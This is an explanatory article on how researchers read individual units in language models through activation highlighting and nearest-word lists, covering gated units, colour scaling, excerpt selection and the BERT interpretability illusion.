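# Activation highlighting and nearest-word lists: reading what individual units in language models respond to

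## Hidden units and the vectors attached to them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It contains tens of thousands to millions of hidden units, small computing elements that each output a single number at each token. Training adjusts the network's weights until the predictions are good, but nobody specifies what each unit should respond to, so researchers must find that out afterwards.

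Researchers mostly use two displays to study what a unit responds to. Activation highlighting colours each token in a text by the unit's activation, the number the unit outputs at that token. A nearest-word list gives the vocabulary tokens whose vectors are closest to a vector belonging to the unit. Highlighting requires running text through the model, while a nearest-word list can be computed from the weights alone.

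### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. When a transformer processes the token "bank" in "She rowed the boat to the bank", it first looks the token up in its embedding table, which holds a vector of d numbers for each vocabulary item. The number d ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in the largest. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector it would have in a sentence about mortgages.

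That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In their account, the stream is the sum of the embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it.

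In each block the attention layer acts first. It fetches information from the streams at earlier positions and adds it to the stream at "bank", which is how "boat" comes to matter. The feed-forward layer then works on the stream at "bank" alone and adds a further vector. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the update at one position as, in words,

new stream = old stream + attention update + feed-forward update,

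where the feed-forward layer reads the stream with the attention update already in it. Models of this kind look only backwards. If the sentence goes on "to deposit a cheque", the vectors at "bank" stay exactly as they were.

After the last block, the model turns the stream into a prediction with its unembedding table, which also holds one vector of d numbers per vocabulary item. The score of a token t is the dot product x · u_t, where x is the final stream vector and u_t is the unembedding vector of t. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the vectors point the same way, near zero when they are close to perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is built by addition, each token's score can be written as a sum of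 separate contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every feed-forward layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

So each word has two vectors, an embedding and an unembedding, and they need not be similar. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no blocks. Such a model only multiplies the embedding table by the unembedding table, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. For it to predict "Obama" after "Barack", the embedding of "Barack" has to point towards the unembedding vector of "Obama" rather than that of "Barack". Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, use a single table for both purposes.

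### A single unit

The hidden units are the elements of the feed-forward layers. Most papers call them neurons. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these units, but Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for any single dimension of any component. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has entries.

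In its plain form a unit computes

a = f(w_in · x)

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Here x is the stream at the current token, rescaled to a standard size. The input vector w_in has d entries, and its dot product with x measures how far the stream points in the direction the unit looks for. The function f is a simple curve. The best-known choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result a is the activation, a single number. The output vector w_out, again with d entries, is what the unit contributes, and a sets how much of it. The whole layer's update is the sum of these contributions over all its units. (The formulas leave out the constant terms that some models add.)

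The function f is also the reason to expect single units to be meaningful. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotating the hidden units would change the model's behaviour, because f acts on each unit separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that units are more likely to be independently meaningful than arbitrary directions are, but this does not guarantee that any particular unit will be.

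Most current models use a gated form. A gated unit has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and its activation is the product of two readings of the stream:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

As before, the unit adds a × w_out to the stream. Meta's Llama models use this version, and Gemma replaces Swish with a slightly different curve. Many papers and code libraries call w_in "up" and w_out "down".

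Swish behaves almost like ReLU, returning nearly z when z is large and positive and nearly zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The other factor, w_in · x, is used unchanged and can take any value, so a gated activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate reading is 3, for example, Swish gives 2.86. A second reading of 2 then makes the activation about 5.7, and the unit adds its output vector multiplied by that amount. If the second reading is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the unit subtracts the same multiple of the vector. A gate reading of −10 makes the activation nearly zero. At a gate reading of −1, however, Swish gives −0.27, so a second reading of −4 produces a positive activation of about 1.1, even though both readings are negative.

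Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out a symmetry in this arrangement. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out flips the sign of the unit's activation at every token but leaves what the unit adds unchanged. The sign of a gated unit's activation on some text is therefore an accident of training, and can be interpreted only together with w_out.

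One unit in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B has an output vector close to the unembedding vector of "again", and both of its input vectors point roughly the opposite way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model over some 20 million tokens using *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a unit's activations by the signs of the two readings. In 67.7 percent of cases the gate reading was positive and the other negative, so the unit lowered the score of "again". At the strongest of these activations, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once", both readings were negative and the unit raised its score. Those activations are positive but small, because Swish never goes far below zero. The largest positive activations came from two positive readings and followed no obvious pattern, so anyone who looked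 only at them would have dismissed the unit.

### Numbers that depend on the text, vectors that do not

A researcher with access to a model can inspect a unit's activation and the vectors attached to the unit. The activation is a number that varies from token to token. It also varies between occurrences of the same word, because attention has already mixed in information from earlier words. Activation highlighting records this number along a passage and shows it as colour.

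A unit's weight vectors stay fixed once training ends. They have d entries, as the word vectors do, so one can take the dot product of a unit's vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and sort the tokens by the result. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe the two ends of the sorted list as the tokens that the unit most strongly promotes and suppresses. For the output vector, this reading follows from the arithmetic, because a unit that adds a × w_out to the stream changes the score of token t by a × (w_out · u_t), apart from the rescaling before the final step. A negative activation swaps the two ends of the list. This calculation covers only the unit's direct effect on the prediction, since later layers also read what the unit has added and may react to it. A list made from an input vector has no such derivation.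 It treats the unit as a detector and shows which word vectors the detector matches, which is informative only to the extent that the stream at that depth still resembles word vectors. With either vector, sorting produces a top ten even for a unit that has little to do with particular words.

Words can also be compared with a vector of activations instead of weights. The activations of one layer at one token form a vector, but it has an entry for each unit, which usually makes it too long to compare with a word vector. Multiplying each activation by its unit's output vector and adding the results gives a vector with d entries. The residual stream already has d entries, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, multiplies the residual stream at any depth by the unembedding table to get a score for every token. The resulting word list applies to one token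 in one text and changes with the context, as highlighting does.

Highlighting is older than the transformer. The recurrent networks that preceded it, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory), process a text one token at a time and carry forward a set of memory cells, using gates to control how much each cell keeps, takes in and passes on. Each cell holds one number at each token, so one can colour a text by its values in the same way. Sajjad and colleagues trace the practice to work on recurrent networks from 2015. However, an LSTM has no residual stream, and a cell's weights do not form the simple pair of input and output vectors described above.

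### What makes a unit fire and what it does when it fires

Highlighting concerns a unit's input, meaning the texts that raise or lower its activation. A word list made from the output vector concerns the unit's effect on the prediction. A unit that fires on French text need not promote French words, since w_in and w_out are separate sets of weights, but people easily assume that it must.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model is dealing with the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the unit, on computer security and the New Testament, seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same. An automatic description based on when the unit activates does not mention "John". The unit's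 gate opens only for negative activations, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector, w_out. A list of the tokens closest to w_out would therefore show tokens the unit suppresses instead of those it promotes.

When a unit's input and output directions line up, the unit can either strengthen or weaken what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) measured the cosine between w_in and w_out, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one, for the units of 12 models. Suppose a unit detects that the stream already leans towards "review" as the next word. If the cosine is near 1, the unit adds more of "review", and if it is near −1, the unit takes some away. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion. In all 12 models the median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative towards the end. A reader could not tell the two kinds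 of unit apart from highlighting alone, because both fire where "review" is a plausible next word.

Ferrando and colleagues describe units that raise or lower the score of every token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, moving the prediction towards common words or away from them. A nearest-word list for such a unit will still show some words, but they are a poor guide to its function because its effect does not correspond to any particular set of words.

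### Ambiguous words and polysemantic units

Polysemy is a property of words such as "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. A polysemantic unit is one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a unit in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The terms are easily confused, and Sajjad and colleagues write of "polysemous neurons", but neither property implies the other. A unit that fires on "bank" only near boats and water is separating the senses of a polysemous word, and may respond to nothing else. A unit that fires on every "bank" could just be responding to the spelling. To be polysemantic, it would have to fire on both riverbanks and tax law, for example, with nothing in common between the texts or between the unit's effects in each case.

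The leading explanation of polysemantic units has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others and spread over many units. Each unit then takes part in many features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes of polysemanticity. For example, the features might be fewer than the units and have exactly perpendicular directions, but those directions might not line up with individual units.

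If superposition is right, single units are the wrong thing to read, and researchers should first recover the hidden directions. They do this by training a second model, most often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first model's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Each of these directions, called learned features, has an activation at every token and a vector that can be compared with words, so activation highlighting and nearest-word lists work on them too. Researchers again disagree about whether this step is necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most units are readable as they are.

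## Colouring text by a unit's activations

To colour a text, a researcher splits it into tokens with the model's tokeniser, then runs the model once over the whole sequence to get every unit's activation at every token. The researcher keeps the activations for one unit, converts each to a shade, usually with white for zero, and prints the text with each shade behind its token.

Two people can follow these steps with the same unit and the same sentence and get quite different pictures. One reason is that they may give the model different amounts of text. An activation depends on everything earlier in the sequence, so cutting off the beginning of a document can change the colours further on. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered all 458,752 units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with passages of at most 95 tokens, the first 30 of which were the model's standard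 chat opening. *GLUScope*, the tool for gated units, uses up to 1,024 tokens of each document. Most of the other differences come from the colour scale.

### The colour scale

Suppose a unit has the activations below on a short excerpt, and its highest activation anywhere in a large corpus is 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| Token | Activation | Shade if the excerpt's maximum sets the scale | Shade if the unit's maximum sets the scale |
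|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | none | none |
| river | 0.2 | 40% | 2% |
| bank | 0.5 | 100% | 5% |
| had | −0.3 | 60% of a second colour, or none | 3% of a second colour, or none |
| flooded | 0.1 | 20% | 1% |

Scaling the colour to the excerpt's maximum activation gives "bank" full colour and makes the unit look like a riverbank detector. Scaling it to the unit's maximum of 10 instead gives "bank" a 5 percent shade, which is hard to tell from white. The second scale is the better guide to what the unit is for, because whatever drives the unit to 10 is probably something other than riverbanks.

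Excerpt scaling is still useful for seeing where in a passage a weak response lies. But every passage with any positive activation contains a fully coloured token, so a reader cannot compare passages by eye. Scaling by the unit's maximum allows this comparison but is sensitive to outliers. If a single odd token in the corpus reaches 40, everything else fades to a quarter of its former strength or less. The maximum is also only the highest value in the corpus used, and a different corpus would give a different one.

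Choi and colleagues used brackets instead of shades, because the language model they used to write descriptions of units did poorly with a list of tokens paired with activations on a scale from 0 to 10. They bracketed the tokens whose activations were above a certain quantile, and lowered the quantile where necessary so that each prompt contained at least three bracketed tokens. Like excerpt scaling, this method has the weakness of marking tokens even when the unit barely activates.

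A display with one colour has to clip negative activations to zero. This loses nothing for a ReLU unit and little for an ungated unit with a smoother activation function such as GELU, which dips only slightly below zero. For an LSTM cell or a gated unit, it can remove half of the behaviour. A display with two colours shows both signs clearly if zero maps to the neutral colour. If the tool instead stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest, say from −2 to 8, zero falls a fifth of the way along the scale, and tokens are tinted even where the unit is inactive.

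### Split words, punctuation and the first token

Tokens are often pieces of words, so a display that colours whole words can hide what a unit responds to. Choi and colleagues describe a unit in the last layer of Llama that activates most strongly on excerpts from a company filing in capital letters, a software bug report, and texts in Russian and Italian. The excerpts include "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". The description that best predicted the unit's activations was a list of fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "stab", with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual values. A description based on stability and reliability, which someone looking at whole words might well have proposed, had a correlation of 0.08.

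Punctuation and line breaks need visible marks because units often fire on them. At each token the model predicts the next one, so a unit that promotes a word tends to fire just before that word would appear. Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B that promotes "review". Its strongest activations include the line break after an e-book's description, where a review is likely to begin. Another unit promotes "well" and fires most strongly on the "Oh" of "Oh, well". An excerpt that stops at the coloured token omits the best clue to what the unit does. *GLUScope* prints two more tokens for this or a similar reason, though the relevant word can come later than that.

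A unit's activation at the first position depends only on the first token, because the model has no access to later tokens. Many tools, including *GLUScope*, put the same marker at the start of every text, so the unit's activation there is the same throughout the corpus. In many transformers, attention heads also put much of their weight on the first position when other positions hold little relevant information, and the stream there can differ greatly from the stream at ordinary words. Under excerpt scaling, if a unit has a large value at the marker, the marker gets full colour and the rest of the text is pale.

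A tool can leave the first position out of the colour scale, but it should not hide special markers, such as the one that opens a text, without a notice, because some units seem to respond to them. Choi and colleagues found 109 units with at least one candidate description that mentioned a special marker.

### Cells that track quotations and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) produced the classic coloured texts in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). Each character is a token in these models and gets its own colour.

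An LSTM cell stores a value c, which can go well above 1 or below −1. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by tanh(c), which maps any number into the range from −1, shown in red, to +1, shown in blue. This scale is the same for all cells and excerpts, so a given shade always stands for the same value. However, strong values become indistinguishable, since tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is 0.999. The network also applies tanh to c when computing the cell's output, but then multiplies the result by an output gate. The colour therefore shows the stored value, which may differ from the cell's output at that character.

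Some cells were easy to interpret. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of a line and fell with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an "if" in the Linux code. Another became more active as the code's indentation deepened.

The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage, even though training sent error signals back through only 100 characters and so could not directly reward the network for remembering an opening quotation mark for longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalised to long ones. Highlighting revealed behaviour that would have been hard to predict from the training set-up, and a reader can check it against the text at a glance.

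Karpathy and colleagues also found some evidence that doesn't depend on the pictures. They compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from counts of what followed the previous 20. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was distinctly better at predicting line breaks, which come roughly every 70 characters, too far apart for the 20-gram model to track. The LSTM must therefore have tracked line length somehow. The comparison does not establish that it relied on the cell in the picture, because they did not switch that cell off to see whether its line-break predictions got worse.

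### The sentiment unit

Two years later, a single unit became well known through the same kind of picture. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always one character. They then fitted a simple classifier to the model's final state to sort reviews into positive and negative, and noticed that it relied heavily on one unit.

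Radford and colleagues coloured reviews by this unit's value, with green for positive and red for negative, and the colours followed the mood of the text as it changed. The figure shows six reviews drawn at random from 100 "high contrast" ones, so it shows the unit at its best. The unit's accuracy as a classifier is stronger evidence. A simple threshold on this one unit classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. The unit also affected what the model wrote. Holding its value at −1 during generation produced mostly negative reviews, although one begins "Great little item," and holding it at +1 produced positive ones.

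Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent to suggest that this one unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. That does not follow, because other units might hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers on every unit except the sentiment unit. Accuracy fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 percent on IMDB, and rose very slightly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews. They also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of these groups did better on the short reviews than the sentiment unit alone.

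So the colours correctly showed what the unit responded to, but not how much information about sentiment lay elsewhere in the model. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and left the language model itself intact, so their result shows where sentiment can be found in the model but doesn't measure how much the model's own predictions depend on the unit.

When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a sentiment unit appeared again but with the opposite sign, as it had in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. The original colour scheme would therefore have shown its positive reviews in red. Readers have to work out what the colours mean separately for each trained model.

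Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the last few words of a text can dominate the state at its last character, which Radford and colleagues used for their classifier. When they added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, the accuracy of a classifier using all the units at the final position dropped from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, not much better than guessing. With long IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to about 50 percent. A reader who looks only at the final colour may therefore mistake the sentiment of the last phrase for that of the whole text.

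### Gated units need more than one colouring

Two colours were enough for the sentiment unit. For gated units, a first step is to treat positive and negative activations as if they came from separate units. Choi and colleagues collected one set of excerpts for a unit's most positive activations and another for its most negative. One unit in Llama had its lowest values on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its highest on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast". A display that clipped negative values would have shown only the phrases about the east.

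Clipping can also hide the activations at which a unit promotes a word. Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. Many of its largest negative activations fell on the word "at" in places that called for "at once", which puzzled them because "at when" is not English. They found "at when" on a web page that looked like a machine-made paraphrase, and suspect that the model learned it from text in which software had replaced "once" with "when". Neither the colours nor the word list alone would have led to this explanation.

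Separating positive from negative activations is still not enough, because the activation is a product of two readings, and it is positive whether both readings are positive or both are negative. Gerstner and Schütze built *GLUScope*, released in February 2026, to address this problem. They ran 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts through OLMo-7B and counted how often each of the four combinations of signs occurred for each unit. For each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 texts with the most extreme values of four quantities: the gate reading, the gate reading after Swish, the second reading, and the final activation.

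Gerstner and Schütze list about 352,000 units for this model, which gives about 7 trillion final activations over 20 million tokens, so keeping everything would have been impractical. The run took about five days on a single graphics processor, and a page for any one unit then takes less than a minute to produce. Each page starts with a table of the counts and extremes, followed by the excerpts. In each excerpt, only the tokens with the sign combination in question are coloured, and the reader can switch between the four quantities or hover over a token to see the exact values.

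Gerstner and Schütze expected from the weights alone that the two readings of the "again" unit, number 9,634 in the last layer, would usually share a sign, because the two input vectors are so similar. The unit's activations show that the signs usually differ, and the readable "again" excerpts all come from the 17.34 percent of cases in which both readings are negative.

The final activation in these excerpts never exceeds 1.58, whereas it reaches 3.48 in excerpts with two positive readings and −5.12 at the negative extreme. On a two-colour scale from −5.12 to 5.12, the strongest "again" excerpt would get a shade of about 31 percent, in the same colour as the excerpts with two positive readings. The top two of those excerpts peak on "door", before "often", and on the last piece of "volcanoes", before "body".

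It is unclear how often this happens. Gerstner and Schütze chose the unit because its weights pointed so plainly to one word, which made the hidden pattern easy to recognise. A unit whose weights point less plainly to one word might have equally meaningful small activations that nobody would notice. Reading the excerpts also takes considerable time, since four quantities in four sign combinations make 16 lists of 16 excerpts for every unit. The website shows only a few selected units, though Gerstner and Schütze have since added activation data for a second model, Gemma-2-2B.

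### LSTMVis and Neuronpedia

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) draws each unit's value as a line above the words instead of colouring them, on the grounds that people judge amounts better from height than from hue. The user starts from a phrase, such as "a little prince", rather than from a unit as in highlighting, and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, and can keep only those that are below it just before and after. It then searches the corpus for other passages where many of the same units are above the threshold, and shows the 50 best matches.

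With a model trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only other noun phrases. The groups of units were informative, but Strobelt and colleagues report that in text and biological data they rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. The cells that Karpathy and colleagues found tracked much the same things, which suggests that the famous pictures show the minority of units that are easy to interpret. In sequences of guitar chords, however, a single unit could stay active for the whole of a standard progression.

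Neuronpedia, a public website that began in 2023, lets people use highlighting without programming. It first asked visitors to explain units in the ordinary sense. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, it then turned to the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which now make up most of its collection. Each feature has a dashboard with coloured excerpts and lists of the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Visitors can also enter their own text to see where the feature fires, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. This is probably the most valuable option, since a reader who thinks a feature responds to measurements can immediately try one sentence with a measurement and one without. Visitors can also select a token in a text and see which features fire most strongly on it.

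The dashboards also give each feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires. In the small model Pythia-70M, for example, Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.017 percent for a feature that an automatic description links to the word "featured". The dashboard draws on 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the feature would fire on roughly 700 of them, or about one in 6,000. A page of coloured excerpts makes such a feature look more common than it is in ordinary text.

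### Where a unit fires and what made it fire

Colour marks the tokens at which a unit fires, not the words that caused it to fire, though readers easily confuse the two. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a shorter account of the sentiment unit, gives an example from a film review, "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The unit's value drops after "lost", as expected, and drops further at the end of the sentence, even though "in the film" expresses no sentiment. Presumably "lost" begins a complaint that the end of the sentence confirms, but someone who read the colour as marking the cause would conclude that the unit treats "film" as a negative word.

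In the quotation cell, the colour is even further from its cause. About 230 characters in a row are coloured, probably all because of the quotation mark at the start, whatever the words inside the quotation are about. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any earlier position, so the cause may be hundreds of tokens before the coloured one, in text that the excerpt leaves out. To find the cause, a researcher has to change or remove earlier words and see whether the activation changes, or trace the unit's input back through the layers.

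## Choosing which excerpts and which units to show

Nobody can read a corpus of millions or billions of tokens for even one unit, so a display shows perhaps 20 coloured excerpts, picked by some rule. Researchers must also choose which units to show, because a paper has room for only a few of the thousands in a model. Either choice can make units look simpler than they are.

### Top excerpts, bands and random firings

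The most common rule is top-k. The researcher runs the model over a corpus, sorts the passages by the unit's highest activation in each, and shows the first k. Sajjad and colleagues describe an early use from 2017, in which researchers took the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each unit and looked for a common theme by hand.

Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda launched in 2022, shows the text that most activates each unit in 25 models. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) report in *DeepDecipher* that it stores the top 20 sequences of 1,024 tokens for each unit, and that the search covered 9 billion tokens for models trained on web pages. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* applies the method to a larger model, searching 4 million examples and keeping the top 32 for each of 458,752 units. The search took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The paper cuts each snippet to 64 tokens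 with the peak activation in the middle, so the reader also sees the text that follows it.

Most tools include each passage only once in a unit's list. Gerstner and Schütze apply this rule in *GLUScope*, no matter how many high activations a text contains. Without it, a single document that repeats one phrase could fill the list.

A top-k list drawn from a larger corpus contains more extreme passages, which makes it a poorer guide to what the unit does on ordinary text. For web text, Neuroscope's lists of 20 sequences come from nearly 9 million, or about one in 440,000. *GLUScope*'s lists of 16 come from 45,734 texts, or about one in 2,900. Garde and colleagues warn that a unit's behaviour at its maximum may not represent its behaviour in general.

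OpenAI's neuron viewer also shows excerpts that activate a unit more weakly. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) built it for *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the units in GPT-2. The viewer groups excerpts into bands, such as the top 0.1 percent of activations and the bottom 50 percent. The data behind it also include a completely random sample of excerpts for each unit.

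*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a compromise called MaxAct\*, which picks 15 excerpts at random from a unit's top 1,000 activations. These are more varied than the top 15 would be, but they still show only strong activations.

The remaining option is to sample at random from all the tokens on which the unit fires. For a ReLU unit or a learned feature, firing means an activation above zero. A GELU unit or a gated unit almost never outputs exactly zero, so the researcher must set a threshold, and a low one will fill the sample with activations too weak to matter.

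### A unit that looks like a chess detector

Suppose a unit responds to numbers that open an item in a sequence, and fires on 100,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind of text | Firings | Share of firings | Range of activations | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move numbers in chess games | 200 | 0.2% | 8 to 10 | 9 |
| Step numbers in recipes | 9,800 | 9.8% | 4 to 8 | 5 |
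| Item numbers in other lists | 90,000 | 90% | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The top 20 excerpts all come from chess games, provided the corpus has at least 20 of them. A reader would naturally call this a chess unit, but chess accounts for only 0.2 percent of its firings. That share rises to 1.3 percent if each firing is weighted by its activation, which may be a better measure because a strong activation adds more to the residual stream than a weak one.

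MaxAct\* would show about three chess excerpts and twelve recipes, but no ordinary lists. Twenty random firings would typically include 18 ordinary lists and two recipes, which would give a good idea of the unit's usual behaviour. But there is only a 4 percent chance that any would come from a chess game, so the reader would probably never learn what activates the unit most strongly.

Whether bands show all three kinds of text depends on where their boundaries lie. With five bands of equal width (0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on) and four excerpts from each, the reader would see eight lists, eight recipes and four chess games, so chess would look like a fifth of what the unit responds to. Ten bands with equal numbers of firings would be little better than a random sample, because the top band would hold 9,800 recipes and 200 chess moves.

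Percentages can also mislead unless the display is labeled with what they are percentages of. The top 0.1 percent of this unit's firings are 100 chess moves, while the top 0.1 percent of all tokens are 10,000 firings, nearly all in recipes. The bottom 50 percent of all tokens contain no firings.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found much the same trade-off with real learned features. They asked a language model to describe each feature from 40 excerpts. Top excerpts tended to produce short, specific descriptions that fit those excerpts but missed much of what else activated the feature. Random samples gave descriptions that covered more of the feature's range but sometimes captured its strongest activations less well. Samples from each tenth of the range sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful.

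All these rules choose passages by the unit's activation, so they leave out passages that fit the theme but do not activate the unit. To find out whether the invented unit stays inactive on most writing about chess, a reader would need passages chosen by subject.

Excerpts can only come from text in the corpus, whatever rule is used to choose them. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 percent of the 131,000 features in each layer's set never fired. When they used the Pile, a text collection closer to the training data, only 1 percent never fired.

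### Unit 221 in BERT

A unit can also fire in every corpus but appear to mean something different in each. The best-known demonstration is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the base version of BERT, an early transformer from Google that reads a sentence in both directions at once. The sentences were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

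BERT puts a special marker at the start of each input, and researchers often use the final layer's 768-entry vector at that marker as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each entry as a unit and ranked whole sentences by its value, which gives a top-k list without coloured tokens.

On the Quora questions, unit 221 had its highest values on questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium on 16 June 2006. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who had only one of these corpora would have reached a clear and consistent interpretation and seen no sign that it was incomplete.

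To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked units at random and showed annotators the top ten sentences for each. They did the same for random directions, which are vectors of 768 random numbers, ranking the sentences by their dot product with each vector. For comparison, they also showed sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, and anything that at least three of the ten sentences shared, including their length, could count as a pattern. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones.

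| What the annotators saw | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit on average.

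In BERT, the top sentences for random directions shared a theme as often as the top sentences for individual units did. One should therefore expect a theme in the top-ten list for almost any direction, and finding one does not show that a unit is special.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95 percent intervals of roughly 61 to 91 percent for units, 66 to 91 for random directions and 5 to 31 for random sentences. The gap between top sentences and random ones is secure. The tie between units and random directions is much less certain, since the true rates could differ by 20 percentage points either way. The rates also varied by corpus. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern for only three of six units and two of six random directions.

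### Why almost any direction has a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, which contain such different kinds of sentences that BERT places each corpus in a separate region of its vector space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The sentences that score highest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

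Pooling the corpora would not necessarily help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for each pair of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled top-ten list would show only one corpus's theme.

This explains why the themes differ between corpora, but not why there are themes at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so questions about songs lie close together, as do questions about mathematics. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject.

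To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances had an average overlap of 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low, so the test does not show how much of the illusion comes from clustering.

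A few unusual sentences also ranked in the top ten for many units. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768 units, and the most outlying 1 percent of questions took up 48 percent of all top-ten places. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most outlying 10 percent of questions.

The last cause they propose is that annotators may see patterns that are not there. The six annotators reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

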